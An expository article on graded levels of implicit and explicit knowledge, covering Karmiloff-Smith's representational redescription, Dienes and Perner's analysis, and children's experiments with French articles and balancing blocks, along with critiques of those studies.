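# Graded levels of explicit knowledge: from what a system can do to what it can say it knows

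## Implicit and explicit knowledge, and why two categories were not enough

Implicit knowledge is, roughly, knowledge that people show in what they do but cannot state, while explicit knowledge is knowledge they can state. Psychologists use both terms in research on memory, perception, learning and child development, and some of the clearest examples come from children. Karmiloff-Smith (1986), in *From meta-processes to conscious access*, describes a task for French-speaking children with two dolls, a boy and a girl, each with a playroom of toys. The experimenter asked one doll to lend a toy, and the child had to work out which doll the experimenter was talking to. The rooms held the same kinds of toy in different numbers, so the child could tell from the article, since "lend me the ball" suits a doll with one ball and "lend me a ball" suits a doll with several. One child, aged five years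 and two months, correctly chose the girl but explained that dolls are for girls, even though both rooms had dolls in them.

Children can also learn to do something with their hands before they can explain it. Thomas and Johnson (2025), in *Karmiloff-Smith from Piaget to neuroconstructivisim*, describe a study in which children had to balance wooden blocks on a thin metal bar. Some blocks were heavier at one end, sometimes because of a hidden weight. Four- and five-year-olds balanced the blocks by feel. They moved a block over the bar, let go, caught it, and tried again until it stayed up. Eight- and nine-year-olds paused first, and some could explain that a block may be heavier on one side. Six- and seven-year-olds made more errors than the youngest children because they had come to believe that things balance in the middle.

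So the youngest children had picked up something about articles, or about weight. The open questions were what form this knowledge took and whether "implicit" and "explicit" cover every form it can take.

### Representations and procedures

A representation is an internal state that stands for something. In *A theory of implicit and explicit knowledge*, Dienes and Perner (1998) argue more strictly that a system represents a fact explicitly only if it has an internal state whose function is to indicate just that fact. The system therefore needs at least two states, one for the fact and another for its absence or for staying noncommittal. A car's fuel light meets this condition because it is on when fuel is low and off otherwise. A system can also be committed to a fact without having a separate state for it. For example, someone who thinks of a man as a bachelor is committed to his being unmarried,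 even if nothing in the thinker's mind stands for "unmarried" by itself.

Knowledge is explicit in the aspects that have their own representation. It is implicit in the aspects that lack one, or that the knower cannot use or report separately. The same piece of knowledge can be explicit in one aspect and implicit in another, so calling it "explicit" means little without specifying the aspect.

A procedure is a routine that runs when its conditions arise. The contrast between procedures and statements comes from early artificial intelligence, where programmers had to decide how to store what a program knew. Dienes and Perner illustrate it with the fact that all men are mortal. A programmer can store the general statement ∀x (Human(x) ⊃ Mortal(x)), "for every x, if x is human then x is mortal", and leave general rules of inference to apply it. Or the programmer can write a specialised routine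 that adds Mortal(b) whenever a human individual b enters the database. Both programs reach the same conclusions about Socrates, but a program with the statement can also consider the rule without applying it, or compare it with other evidence. A program with only the routine can do neither, because no state in it stands for the rule. The rule's generality shows only in the routine running every time. The routine is fast, however, because it has no large database to search.

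Psychologists adopted the distinction under the names procedural and declarative knowledge. For the children, Karmiloff-Smith restricts "procedure" to something that runs only as a whole, whose parts the child cannot reach or work on separately.

### Three pairs that come apart

Psychologists tend to conflate three contrasts: procedural and declarative, unconscious and conscious, and unverbalised and verbalised. Kirsh (2009), in *Knowledge, explicit vs implicit*, describes the prevailing usage as such a combination, in which implicit knowledge is what a person cannot bring out, make directly conscious or articulate. Kirsh adds that, in practice, cognitive psychologists base the distinction on whether people can put the information into words.

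These properties naturally go together, because telling someone a fact normally requires representing it as a fact, and a person whose skill exists only as a routine has nothing to tell. Dienes and Perner accept that the properties cluster for reasons like these, but they still distinguish four dimensions that others treat as one: whether a procedure contains the knowledge, whether the knowledge is declarative, how accessible it is, and how explicit it is. Experiments have also found cases where properties that usually occur together do not.

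Unconscious knowledge may not always be procedural. Suppose an experimenter flashes the word "doctor" for about ten milliseconds and covers it almost at once with a patterned mask, so that viewers are unaware of it. They then see "nurse" and have to decide whether it is a real word. They decide faster than they do after a flash of "table". This effect, called priming, shows that they retain something about "doctor", though they cannot declare it. What they retain is hardly a skill or a habit. The memory researcher Larry Squire, whose classification Dienes and Perner discuss, lists priming beside skills and habits as a separate kind of nondeclarative memory.

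A word can also influence what people say without their knowing that they saw it. If the flashed word is "butter" and the experimenter then asks for the names of milk products, people say "butter" more often than they would have without the flash. When the experimenter asks which word has just appeared, they normally cannot use the same information to answer. Karmiloff-Smith also allows for the reverse, conscious knowledge in a spatial or bodily code without words, though she offers that level as a speculation.

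Blindsight blurs the line between knowledge that people can use at will and knowledge that they cannot. Patients with this condition, which follows damage to the visual cortex, report seeing nothing in part of their visual field. As Dienes and Perner recount, Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues told a patient in 1974 that a light would appear that he would not be able to see, and asked him to guess where it was and point to it. He pointed more convincingly than patients had in a study a year earlier, and Dienes and Perner credit the instruction to guess. He could use the light's position to make a deliberate movement when asked, but could not sincerely report seeing the light. Changing the wording of the request changed how much knowledge the patient appeared to have, so experimenters need to take wording into account when they test for such knowledge.

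Karmiloff-Smith wanted more categories because of what children do after they can use articles correctly but before they can explain their use. Some children interrupted themselves to replace an article that was already clear enough ("the girl... a girl offers the dog a bone"), at an age when few could explain their choice of article by reference to the words themselves. A routine that already produced adequate speech would give them nothing to repair, so Karmiloff-Smith inferred that they had reorganised what they knew about articles without being aware of it.

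Any single line between implicit and explicit knowledge misclassifies some of these cases. If knowledge is explicit whenever it can be spoken, the "butter" in the list of milk products counts as explicit, although the speaker has no idea where it came from. If knowledge is explicit only when the person is aware of it, the child who has reorganised her knowledge of articles falls into the same category as a child who has only learned the right routine for each occasion.

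Dienes and Perner also object to treating "explicit" as a synonym for "conscious". This would make the word redundant, and it wouldn't explain why anyone should call Karmiloff-Smith's unconscious reorganisations a step towards explicitness. They reject treating "implicit" as a synonym for "inaccessible" because, they argue, all knowledge must be accessible to something, or there would be no evidence that anyone had it.

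### Two ways of grading

Annette Karmiloff-Smith (1938–2016) was a developmental psychologist born in London. According to *Annette Dionne Karmiloff-Smith* (Elman, Tyler and Johnson, 2018), she was a bored United Nations interpreter in Geneva when she recognised Jean Piaget, the founding figure of the field, in a bookshop and followed him to his lecture. She took her doctorate in Geneva and spent most of her career in London.

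Karmiloff-Smith's account grades knowledge by the format into which the system has recoded it. *Précis of Beyond modularity* (Karmiloff-Smith, 1994) describes how information "in" a cognitive system gradually becomes explicit knowledge "to" that system, a process she called representational redescription. Knowledge begins inside a procedure (level I). The child then recodes it so that other processes can work on its parts, at first unconsciously (E1), then consciously (E2), and finally in a form the child can put into words (E3). Each recoding loses some detail but makes the knowledge more widely usable, and the original procedure stays in place. Behavioural mastery, meaning stable success, triggers the process, whereas Piaget thought conflict and contradiction drove development. Thomas and Johnson report that she eventually gave up the specific phases and levels she proposed in 1986, though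 she returned to the general idea late in her career. It is therefore safer to treat the number of levels as a hypothesis and ask what the experiments support.

Zoltan Dienes, an experimental psychologist at the University of Sussex, and Josef Perner, a developmental psychologist at the University of Salzburg, begin with the sentence "I know that this is a cat." It has a content (this is a cat), an attitude towards that content (knowing) and a holder of the attitude (I). Dienes and Perner grade knowledge by how many of these parts the knower represents. The parts form a partial hierarchy, in which representing a higher part requires representing those below it. For example, nobody can represent knowing that this is a cat without representing that this is a cat. The scheme makes sense of the "butter" experiment. The viewer represents a property, the word "butter", but not that any event on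 the screen had that property. This is enough to move "butter" up the viewer's list of milk products, but not enough to answer a question about what was on the screen.

Karmiloff-Smith proposed a process that unfolds over time, with a trigger and a direction, but was less exact about what becomes explicit at each step. Dienes and Perner say they mean to supply this missing part. Their analysis describes how a piece of knowledge is structured at a given moment, and doesn't by itself explain why a child would move up the hierarchy at a particular age.

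### What an observer can read and what the system can use

Both accounts depend on accessibility, meaning which other processes in the same system (action, inference, speech) can use a piece of knowledge. The four-year-old can use her feel for a block when she handles it, but she can't put it into words. Until recently, psychologists could study accessibility only by setting tasks and asking questions. Recordings of internal states, from brains or artificial networks, offer two further kinds of evidence, either of which is easily mistaken for accessibility.

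Information is decodable if an outside observer can read it from a system's internal states. Suppose a researcher records a child's brain activity while the child balances a block. The researcher then trains a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to tell from the recordings which end of the block is heavier. If the classifier succeeds on new recordings, the information is decodable. Researchers call such a classifier a probe. Information is linearly decodable if the probe can succeed using only a weighted sum, which means that it multiplies each recorded signal by a fixed number, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold.

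The other is intervention, in which the researcher changes an internal state and observes which behaviours change with it. If changing the state made the child shift the block to the left, the state would be part of what guides her hand.

Neither result would establish that the child has explicit knowledge of the weight. Decodability depends on what the observer can do with the recordings, and the child does not have the observer's probe. Karmiloff-Smith made the same point about behaviour. The French word "un" means both "a" and "one", and any listener can hear that a child uses the same word for both. But on her account, the child at first learns each use as a separate routine, and nothing in the child's mind yet represents what the routines have in common.

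Artificial neural networks make the gap as wide as possible, because the experimenter can inspect every state and connection. In *Representational Redescription*, McClelland (2021) recalls presenting a simple network in 1987 that reproduced the stages children go through in judging a balance scale. Karmiloff-Smith told him afterwards that he had dealt with implicit knowledge but left out the redescription, which she considered more important. In 1993, she and the philosopher Andy Clark wrote that what such networks learn stays implicit in their functioning, however well they perform.

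Intervention fails to separate implicit from explicit knowledge for a different reason. In their reply to critics, Perner and Dienes (1999) point out that implicit knowledge, on their analysis, has causal effects. A procedure without effects would be useless. Altering the state behind a child's feel for balance should therefore change where she puts the block, whether or not she represents anything about weight as a fact.

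Both accounts imply that information is not explicit for a system just because an observer can read it from the system's internal states or because it drives the system's behaviour. They differ on what to look for next. Karmiloff-Smith's account suggests looking for other processes in the system that can take the knowledge apart and use the pieces. Dienes and Perner's suggests looking for a further state that marks the content as a fact or marks the system itself as knowing it.

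## French articles: correct use before explanation

Karmiloff-Smith gave the most detailed account of representational redescription in 1986, using French determiners. Determiners are words such as "a", "the" and "my" that go before a noun and help a listener work out which thing the speaker means. One determiner often has several functions, and the right choice depends on what else is in view. An experimenter can therefore lay out toys, know in advance which determiners would work, and compare what children say, what they go back and change, and how they explain their choice. Karmiloff-Smith argued that children first use determiners correctly, then make changes that no listener needs, and finally explain their choices.

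### What each format allows

A French-speaking child may say "un mouchoir" to ask for any handkerchief, to count one handkerchief, or to name the object ("that's a handkerchief"). At level I, each use is a separate routine, and the child cannot use part of one in another. Karmiloff-Smith uses this to explain why children who succeed at one task often fail to apply what they learned to a similar one.

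At level E1 the child has made a second record of the same knowledge, in the same code as the first (linguistic for a word, spatial for a route, bodily for a movement). Other processes can access the parts of this record, so they can compare uses of "un" and register that one sound has several functions. All of this happens outside awareness. The new record keeps the word's meaning and function but loses some details that the routine still holds, such as phonetic constraints. Karmiloff-Smith compares this with a program that Thomas Evans wrote in the 1960s to solve picture analogies. The program described a drawing as points, then lines, then shapes. The description in shapes contained no points or lines, but it was better suited to comparing pictures.

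At level E2 the child has recoded the knowledge again in the same code and can be conscious of it, though not necessarily in words. At level E3 the child has translated it into an abstract code common to language, space, time and movement. Until then a child may know the same thing in two codes without a link between them. The common code is close enough to language for the child to put much of the knowledge into words. Karmiloff-Smith considered the ability to tell others a by-product, not the reason children build the code.

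Karmiloff-Smith treated E2 and E3 as one level when she analysed her data, and merged them as E2/3 in her 1992 book, *Beyond Modularity*, because she had no evidence to separate them. The determiner study therefore bears on three conditions: a routine, a record the child uses without being aware of it, and a record the child can talk about.

Stating a rule does not by itself put a child at E3. Sara Hennessy found that children could repeat a teacher's arithmetic principles perfectly while their own methods for doing sums broke them. Karmiloff-Smith's explanation is that the words had come from the teacher, and the children had not yet connected them to their methods. Speech is a sign of redescription only when it expresses something the child's own procedures already contained.

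### Correct, odd, then correct again

The formats describe how a child holds a piece of knowledge. Karmiloff-Smith adds three phases, which describe what the child is doing with it.

In phase 1 the child tries to match adult speech, comparing "un mouchoir" with what adults say in similar situations and adjusting if the two differ. Corrections from adults sometimes help but aren't necessary. When the child's phrase matches the adults', the child stores it as a routine without checking it against other routines, so inconsistent routines can coexist. The phase ends when the child's use of the word brings only positive feedback.

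Phase 2 begins after this success. The child pays less attention to adult speech and works on the stored routines, copying them into E1 form and linking them. Some children start to say "un de mouchoir" when they mean one handkerchief, while keeping "un mouchoir" for "a handkerchief". Adults use "un mouchoir" for both, as the children did before. Karmiloff-Smith compares the added "de" to counting on one's fingers, an outward prop that helps the child keep apart two meanings that the child has only just linked to one word. She found something similar with "même" ("same"), which children split into "même" and "même de" to separate "the same one" from "the same kind".

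By phase 3 the links are stable, the child takes account of adult speech again, and the "de" disappears. A recording of the child's "un mouchoir" would now sound the same as one from phase 1, but on Karmiloff-Smith's account a single word with several linked functions has replaced a set of unrelated routines. The evidence for this difference comes from the odd forms the child uses between these two phases.

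None of the three phases requires awareness. In the 1986 paper, a child in phase 3 is still working with E1 records, and conscious access comes only after the cycle is complete. McClelland simplifies this account by matching three levels of representation to the three phases and treating the knowledge of phase 3 as potentially conscious.

Karmiloff-Smith made success the trigger because children keep changing forms that already work, which failure alone cannot explain. She was arguing in particular against the psychologists John Marshall and John Morton, who proposed in 1978 that awareness of language comes from a mechanism for detecting errors, which the child then locates and repairs. She pointed out that, if so, children would never become aware of any part of language they learned without errors.

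She also reasoned that success should come first, because a child can notice a conflict between two stored uses only when both are stable enough to compare. Failure still matters in phase 1, where it helps the child build the routines. But "un de mouchoir" is better evidence that change can happen without failure than that success causes it. A child whose speech has become stable is also older, has heard more French and may be able to hold more in mind, and any of these could contribute to the change.

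The old routines survive because the child still has to talk during the reorganisation, and because the routines hold details that the newer records lack. *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets*, a commentary on later work by Karmiloff-Smith and Andy Clark, describes the result as a "multi-levelled representational array" from which the child can choose the level that suits the task.

Karmiloff-Smith thought that which level of knowledge a child uses depends on what the child is trying to do. In one study, five-year-olds asked to repeat the last sentence of a story repeated the whole sentence, not just the last clause, so they must have had some grasp of what a sentence is. In another study, researchers asked children directly whether various items were words, and on some tasks children did not consistently accept articles as words until after the age of eleven. Karmiloff-Smith argued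 that unconscious knowledge was enough for the five-year-olds because they needed the idea of a sentence only in order to repeat something, whereas the children judging words needed conscious knowledge because the judgement was itself the goal. The comparison is suggestive, but the two studies used different concepts as well as different tasks. She used the same idea to explain why children who fail to balance a block can balance the same block while building a house.

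The phases also repeat, and they do not correspond to ages. A child goes through them for "un" ("a"), again for "le" ("the"), and again for the relation between the two, so one child can be in phase 1 for one form and in phase 2 for another. Before the cycle for the relation, the child can use both articles correctly but cannot yet infer from hearing "un" why the speaker avoided "le".

Karmiloff-Smith thought that children link verbs such as "give" and "put", which overlap in meaning. This would explain the occasional errors that Melissa Bowerman, who studied children's language, had reported after a period of correct use. Children go further with determiners and organize them into a system, because the choice of one depends on which others the speaker has already used. For example, someone who has just mentioned "a boy" can next call him "the boy" or "he".

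### What the children said and what they changed

Karmiloff-Smith analysed 996 responses from French-speaking children aged 4 to 12. Of these, 514 were comments about a choice of words and 482 were repairs, in which children interrupted or corrected themselves. Most came from experiments she reported in 1979, and some of the repairs from a later study of storytelling. She left out comments about grammatical gender, because children might have picked those up from learning to write at school.

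Some of the comments were spontaneous. One child aged six years and ten months said "the shoe" and added that she had been about to say "the red shoe", but there weren't two shoes. The experimenter prompted other comments by asking children, just after they had spoken or answered, why they had said "the apple" or how they knew which doll she was talking to. Karmiloff-Smith sorted the comments strictly by what the children said aloud.

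The simplest explanations appealed to general knowledge, such as boys liking cars. Others mentioned only the object. In the task with two dolls and their playrooms, a child just under five said that the experimenter was talking to the boy "because it's his whistle". More advanced explanations compared the objects, for instance by noting that the boy had three balls and the girl only one. Other children mentioned the word itself. One seven-year-old did this by stressing the "a" in "lend me a pen". The most advanced explanations mentioned a word that the speaker could have used but had not. A child aged eight years and seven months explained that the experimenter was talking to the boy, who had several bells, and that she would have said "your bell" rather than "a bell" to the girl, who had one.

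The repairs fell into three groups. In the first, children added a description the listener did not need, as when a child with only one toy church in view changed "the church" to "the tiny little church". In the second, they corrected an error. With several books present, one child changed "you hid the book" to "a book". In the third, they changed a phrase that already identified the object. One child said "you hid the pink duck" and then "the duck", when there was only one duck. French intonation helps listeners notice such changes, because the voice normally rises on a noun if a colour word will follow and falls if none will.

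A task with toy vehicles produced some of the most telling repairs. The child and one experimenter each had a parking lot. A second experimenter moved some vehicles into a garage while the first was not looking, and the child then had to tell the first which ones to move. If both lots had red cars but only the child's had gone into the garage, the child had to say "my red cars". Only the child's lot had yellow cars, so "my yellow cars" and "the yellow cars" would both work. Even so, a child aged nine years and one month said "my yellow cars" and changed it to "the yellow cars". Another nine-year-old, unusually advanced for her age, explained that "my" would be necessary if the other lot had yellow cars too, but it had none, so "the" was better even though the cars were hers.

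The table gives the results by age. Percentages are shares of that age group's comments or repairs.

| Age | Number of comments | Comments on the word alone | Comments on the system of words | Number of repairs | Repairs of errors | Needless repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 22 | 0% | 0% | 54 | 72% | 13% |
| 5 | 58 | 4% | 0% | 75 | 65% | 28% |
| 6 | 51 | 22% | 3% | 71 | 39% | 58% |
| 7 | 97 | 35% | 5% | 83 | 12% | 84% |
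| 8 | 108 | 25% | 15% | 73 | 17% | 82% |
| 9 | 105 | 36% | 48% | 62 | 3% | 97% |
| 10 | 37 | 54% | 37% | 37 | 0% | 100% |
| 11 to 12½ | 36 | 19% | 77% | 27 | 4% | 92% |

In this table, "needless" counts only changes to an expression that already worked and excludes added descriptions, which were a small share at every age. Of the four-year-olds' comments, 81% mentioned only the object. Comparisons between objects made up roughly half of the comments from ages five to eight, then fell to 15% at nine.

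Comments and repairs develop in the same direction, but repairs develop much earlier. At age seven, 84% of repairs were changes that no listener needed, while only 5% of comments mentioned another word the speaker could have used. Karmiloff-Smith concluded that children can complete their reorganisation of determiners without conscious access to it. In her view, what they later say about determiners reflects that change rather than guiding it.

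### How much a needless repair can show

When there is only one duck, saying "the pink duck" makes clear which duck the child means but suggests that there may be ducks of other colours. A child who drops "pink" to avoid this must have some link between using the adjective and leaving it out. Separate level I routines provide no such link, which supports the inference to E1. The knowledge does not appear to have reached E2/3, since few children of this age can explain such a choice.

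One could also explain the same repair as the child following a rule of conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed several such rules, including one against giving more information than the listener needs. Karmiloff-Smith agreed that the original utterances broke Grice's rules, but argued that this was not an alternative to her account, because a child can be sensitive to such a rule only after linking the expressions it applies to. Her argument is plausible for the choice between "my" and "the", but less convincing for the duck, where a child might simply have learned that short descriptions are enough.

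Also, the percentages show what share of repairs were needless, not how often children made needless repairs. As children make fewer errors, they have fewer to correct, so the needless share would rise even if the number of needless repairs stayed the same. The totals suggest that this only partly explains the rise, since needless repairs increased from about 7 among four-year-olds to about 70 among seven-year-olds, while corrections of errors fell from about 39 to about 10. But nobody can turn these totals into rates without the number of children and utterances at each age. Karmiloff-Smith warned against relying on the precise figures, because some four-year-olds had not been asked for explanations and the oldest children had not done every task.

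The gap between repairs and comments may be partly due to how Karmiloff-Smith scored them. A comment counted as being about the system only if the child named the alternative aloud, whereas a repair counted if an observer could see from the toys that it was unnecessary. A child who understood the contrast between "a" and "the" but answered only "because you said 'the'" went into the lower category. This strictness kept her from reading too much into what children said, but it also raised the measured age of awareness. The gap is so wide at seven that scoring is unlikely to account for all of it.

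The world-knowledge comments raise a further difficulty. Karmiloff-Smith says that all the comments came from children who had done the tasks correctly. Yet in one task, where children heard that a boy "took the apple" and had to say how many apples there were, some wrongly answered "lots". By her percentages, there were fewer than ten world-knowledge comments, so the general trend would hold without them.

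Phase 3 is harder to find in these data. Karmiloff-Smith expected needless repairs to disappear once the links were stable, but they made up 92% of repairs in the oldest group. Their number fell from about 70 at age seven to about 25 in the oldest group, but the oldest children did fewer tasks. She also took a fluent change from "my" to "the" by a child aged seven years and seven months as a sign that this part of the child's system was probably already stable. A needless repair can therefore mean that the reorganisation is either under way or finished. The disappearance of "un de mouchoir" fits phase 3 better than the repairs do.

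Evidence from German suggests a larger role for awareness. Karin Böhme tested children's use and awareness of possessives and grammatical gender twice, five months apart. Children with high awareness at the first test tended to perform well at the second, but good performance at the first predicted neither performance nor awareness at the second. If awareness only followed success, one would expect the reverse. Karmiloff-Smith replied that Böhme had provoked awareness by asking children to find, correct and explain errors, and that such exercises may improve later performance without showing how children learn when nobody questions them. The reply is reasonable, but it limits Karmiloff-Smith's own conclusion to what children do unprompted.

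Even adults cannot always explain their linguistic choices. In a pilot study, Karmiloff-Smith found that older children and adults who were not linguists could not say why they had used a pronoun or a full noun at a particular point in a conversation. They easily noticed when a speaker corrected "he" to "she", but often missed a repair that affected only the conversation's cohesion. When they did notice one, they wrongly explained it as a way to avoid ambiguity. Karmiloff-Smith suggested that such choices have to be made too quickly for conscious access. So redescription does not always produce knowledge that a person can state, and a confident explanation may not describe what guided the speaker.

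### Format or use

The repairs suggest a change in the child, but not necessarily a record in a new format. Carassa and Tirassa (1994) argue in *Representational redescription and cognitive architectures* that the model concerns how a system uses knowledge, not how it represents that knowledge.

Two accounts could explain why the child says "un de mouchoir". Karmiloff-Smith would say that the child copied each routine for "un" into a record with accessible parts, and that other processes then compared the copies. But the child may have had only one record all along, and a comparison process may have become able to use it. This second account is hard to dismiss because Karmiloff-Smith's definitions make it difficult to tell apart from her own. She describes level I by what the child cannot do with a routine, and says that the first redescription stays in the same code.

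Two claims in Karmiloff-Smith's 1986 paper, if true, would also mean that children form a new record rather than use the existing one in a new way. One is that the new record is a copy that loses detail. If so, a child working from the copy should lack something that the same child still has when running the original routine. The other is that the routine survives, so it and the copy could disagree. A child might then make mistakes when working from the copy but succeed when the routine takes over. The determiner data contain no clear case of this. The children's odd forms show added markings and second thoughts, neither of which requires two contradictory records.

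In *Beyond representational redescription*, Fiona Spensley (1997) objected that elements of Karmiloff-Smith's model "elude definition", including behavioural success, implicit information, internally driven metaprocesses and the details of the levels. Karmiloff-Smith used "metaprocesses" to mean the unconscious operations that check, copy and compare stored routines.

In 1986 Karmiloff-Smith described behavioural success as a match between the child's speech and adults', with only positive feedback. She did not specify how long the match has to last or how many errors it allows. Without such a standard, a researcher who sees "un de mouchoir" can always conclude that the child must have mastered "un" beforehand. Researchers could avoid this circular reasoning by setting the standard in advance and following the same children over time, but the determiner analysis compared age groups.

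The first problem with implicit information is that Karmiloff-Smith is inconsistent about how much each of the child's first routines covers. She sometimes writes as if the child had one routine for each job of "un", and sometimes as if the child had stored many identical or slightly different entries. A routine for counting covers every countable object, so a child who has one has already done some generalising, whereas a child with a separate entry for each occasion may have done none. Spensley (1995), in *Representational redescription and the development of cognitive flexibility*, considers routines at several levels, from the single instance to the general function, and rejects the idea that knowledge begins in procedural form at all.

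It is also unclear how redescription starts. Even if nothing can reach the parts of a level I routine, something must read the routine to copy it with its parts exposed. Karmiloff-Smith assigned this work to the metaprocesses without explaining how they do it. The metaprocesses must also recognise when a routine has become stable. Bonatti (1997) raises timing too in *How far beyond modularity?*, arguing that "the mystery of the cognitive clock" is a problem for Karmiloff-Smith's account. A stability criterion specifies what should start the change, but not what in the child tracks stability.

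In Spensley's alternative, Recursive Re-Representation, children form new representations of their own behaviour and surroundings instead of operating directly on their existing ones, so no process has to read closed routines. They group information into larger units, which lets them do more with limited mental capacity. A child could then notice that "un" has several uses by attending to speech, including their own. Spensley kept Karmiloff-Smith's central idea that flexibility depends on the level at which someone represents a task, but dropped success as a requirement.

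Karmiloff-Smith accepted that the model needed more precision, and she discussed the need for more formal models of development in the summary of her 1992 book. But even the 1986 version ruled out some results. She wrote that several of her hypotheses would fail if five-year-olds could refer explicitly to systems of words, and none of the 58 comments from five-year-olds did so. She also made a prediction about children with hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain, some of whom spoke fluently despite very low IQs. If they had learned determiners only through phase 1 processes, they should use them correctly but never make the needless repairs that other children make.

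## Balancing blocks and drawing impossible houses: tests of the levels

If children keep an old routine after recoding it, the routine and the newer record should sometimes give different results. Children's use of French articles offered no clear case of this, but block balancing may. Six-year-olds, who believe that things balance in the middle, fail with blocks that four-year-olds can balance by feel.

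### Failing where younger children succeed

The block experiment is older than the theory. In *If you want to get ahead, get a theory*, Karmiloff-Smith and Inhelder (1974) tested 44 children aged about four and a half to nine and a half at a Geneva school. Some of the uneven blocks had a second block glued to one end, so a child could see which end was heavier. Others had metal hidden inside. About a year later, the experimenters gave 23 of the children harder problems. In one, a child had to leave a block balanced on the bar and balance another in front of it that looked similar but had a very different centre of gravity.

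Many of the four- to six-year-olds began by placing a block at any point on the bar and letting go. When it fell, they tried again while pressing on it from above. They then tried it lengthwise, widthwise and on end, and often kept trying other positions after finding one that worked. Karmiloff-Smith and Inhelder proposed that children can interpret the same result in two ways. A child who only wants the block to stay up sees a fall as a failure. If she has an idea about what makes things balance, she also cares whether the idea is right, so it is a problem for her when a block balances that she expected to fall. They called such ideas "theories-in-action" because the ideas guide children's actions even if the children never state them.

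Karmiloff-Smith later reduced these observations to three phases, which Spensley summarises. The youngest children, who balanced every block by feel, picked them at random and treated each as a new problem. Those who believed that blocks balance at their middle said the uneven ones were impossible to balance, even when the experimenter had left an identical block balanced on the bar. The oldest children also started at the middle, but they shifted a block when it tipped and used what they had learned from it on the next block of the same kind.

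Karmiloff-Smith took the first phase as evidence of level I, because the children seemed to have separate routines and no way to transfer anything between them. She argued that in the second phase an unconscious process had extracted what the routines had in common and produced an overly general rule, an E1 record. In the third phase, children could combine the rule with what they felt, and some could explain it.

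Early success by hand may involve very little understanding. In *Children's (Mis)understanding of the Balance Beam*, Filion and Sirois (2021) showed children pictures of a scale over a video call and asked what each arm would do. Nine of the 20 four- and five-year-olds gave at least one answer that is impossible for a rigid beam, such as both arms going down, while none of the 20 nine- and ten-year-olds did. Asking about each arm separately may have encouraged such answers, and the children did not handle the scale.

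When the experimenter asked children in the second phase to close their eyes, they went back to balancing by feel and succeeded. This is the most useful observation for the theory because it shows that they still had the old routine and that their belief about the middle had been overriding it.

The belief need not be a recoded copy of the routine, because a child could learn from a seesaw or a teacher that things balance in the middle. Closing her eyes would then make the belief harder to apply because she could no longer see the middle. Spensley found some support for an outside source. The five-year-olds in her own study who insisted on balancing blocks in the middle could often put this belief into words, and when she asked what they knew about balancing, they described the scales they had used at school.

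A dip in performance also doesn't always mean that children have reorganised what they know. The psychologist Robert Siegler asked children to predict which side of a scale would go down when the weights and their distances from the centre varied. *The Balance-Scale Task Revisited* (Hofman, Visser and colleagues, 2015) sets out the rules he proposed. Consider problems where one side has more weight, the other has its weight further out, and the heavier side goes down. A child who looks only at weight will always get these right. A child who knows that distance also matters, but not how to combine the two, has to guess between left, right and balanced, and will be right about a third of the time. A child who multiplies weight by distance will always be right again. Scores fall and then recover, even though each child knows more than the one before.

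The 1974 paper also did not report how many children behaved in each way, so Spensley repeated part of the experiment with 30 children aged four to eight. The table shows the percentage of each age group that balanced each of four small blocks.

| Age | Even | Slightly uneven, hidden weight | Uneven, visible weight | Very uneven, hidden weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 20% |
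| 5 | 83% | 33% | 17% | 0% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 75% | 63% |
| 7 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The five-year-olds did worse than the four-year-olds, as the theory requires, but the four-year-olds had not mastered the task. Only one of the five four-year-olds could balance the most uneven block. All five started at the middle, and they took longer the further a block's balance point was from the middle. A child who set each block down at random and then adjusted by feel should have needed about the same time for every block. Karmiloff-Smith and Inhelder had noticed an early preference for the middle in 1974 and attributed it to an interest in symmetry, but Karmiloff-Smith left it out of her later accounts.

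Spensley's figures are weak evidence. The age groups were very small, the four-year-olds had a bar more than twice as wide, and the five-year-olds gave up more easily. She also changed the procedure between age groups and wrote that she should have run the experiment again. Krist, Horz and Schönfeld re-examined block balancing in 2005 and reported no evidence of redescription. The dip at five or six therefore has some support, but the easy success that should come before it is much less certain.

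### How many levels, and in what order

Karen Pine and David Messer, psychologists in England, turned the block task into a more regular test. They used ruler-like wooden beams with small blocks attached. Four were symmetrical and balanced at the middle, and four were asymmetrical and balanced off-centre. A child's level depended on which beams she could balance and how she explained the balancing. *More gestures than answers* (Pine, Lufkin and Messer, 2004) gives the criteria for six levels, including two that it describes as transitions.

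| Level | Symmetrical beams balanced | Asymmetrical beams balanced | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit | Two or more | Two or more | None, or no mention of weight or distance |
| Implicit Transition | One at most | One at most | As above, but the child places every beam near its middle |
| Abstraction Non-Verbal (E1) | Two or more | One at most | The child uses the middle every time without stating the rule |
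| Abstraction Verbal (E1) | Two or more | One at most | The child says that beams have to go in the middle |
| Explicit Transition | Two or more | Two or more | The child says where to put each kind of beam, but not why |
| Explicit (E3) | Two or more, usually all | Two or more, usually all | The child says that a longer side makes up for less weight |

Pine and Messer tested 168 children aged five to nine in 1999, and 80 of them believed that everything balances in the middle. In another group of 140 children of the same ages, 41 had reached E3, and most of the others were at one of the two Abstraction levels. The belief is therefore common, and it does not depend on the blocks used in Geneva. In Spensley's much smaller study, only some of the five-year-olds held rigidly to the middle, and she suggested that not every child may go through this step.

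The two Abstraction levels are a problem for Karmiloff-Smith's original model, in which a child at E1 is not aware of the rule she follows. Many children said that beams have to go in the middle while they were still failing to balance the asymmetrical ones. Pine and colleagues found no sign of E2, the level of conscious knowledge without words, among more than 300 children. They doubted that E2 could come after E1 if children can already put their E1 knowledge into words. The evidence thus favours more than two levels, but not the four that Karmiloff-Smith proposed.

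The children put every beam in the middle, just as they said, so it is hard to defend the original model by arguing that they had picked up the phrase from adults and had not connected it to what they did. Karmiloff-Smith made a similar argument about children who could recite arithmetic principles.

Whether the levels come in a fixed order is partly a matter of definition, because a child who balances both kinds of beam and explains why will always rank above one who cannot, whatever route she took. To find out how children actually move between levels, researchers have to follow the same children over time. Pine and Messer (2003) did so and found that children tended to move from Implicit through the Abstraction levels to E3. Butler (2007), in *Evaluating the Utility and Validity of the Representational Redescription Model*, followed children through four sessions with the beams and found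 that some ended at a lower level than they had started. Weber, Reuter and Leuchter (2020), in *The Impact of a Construction Play on 5- to 6-Year-Old Children's Reasoning*, describe a similar order, in which children first try to balance everything at its middle and later take account of how the weight is distributed.

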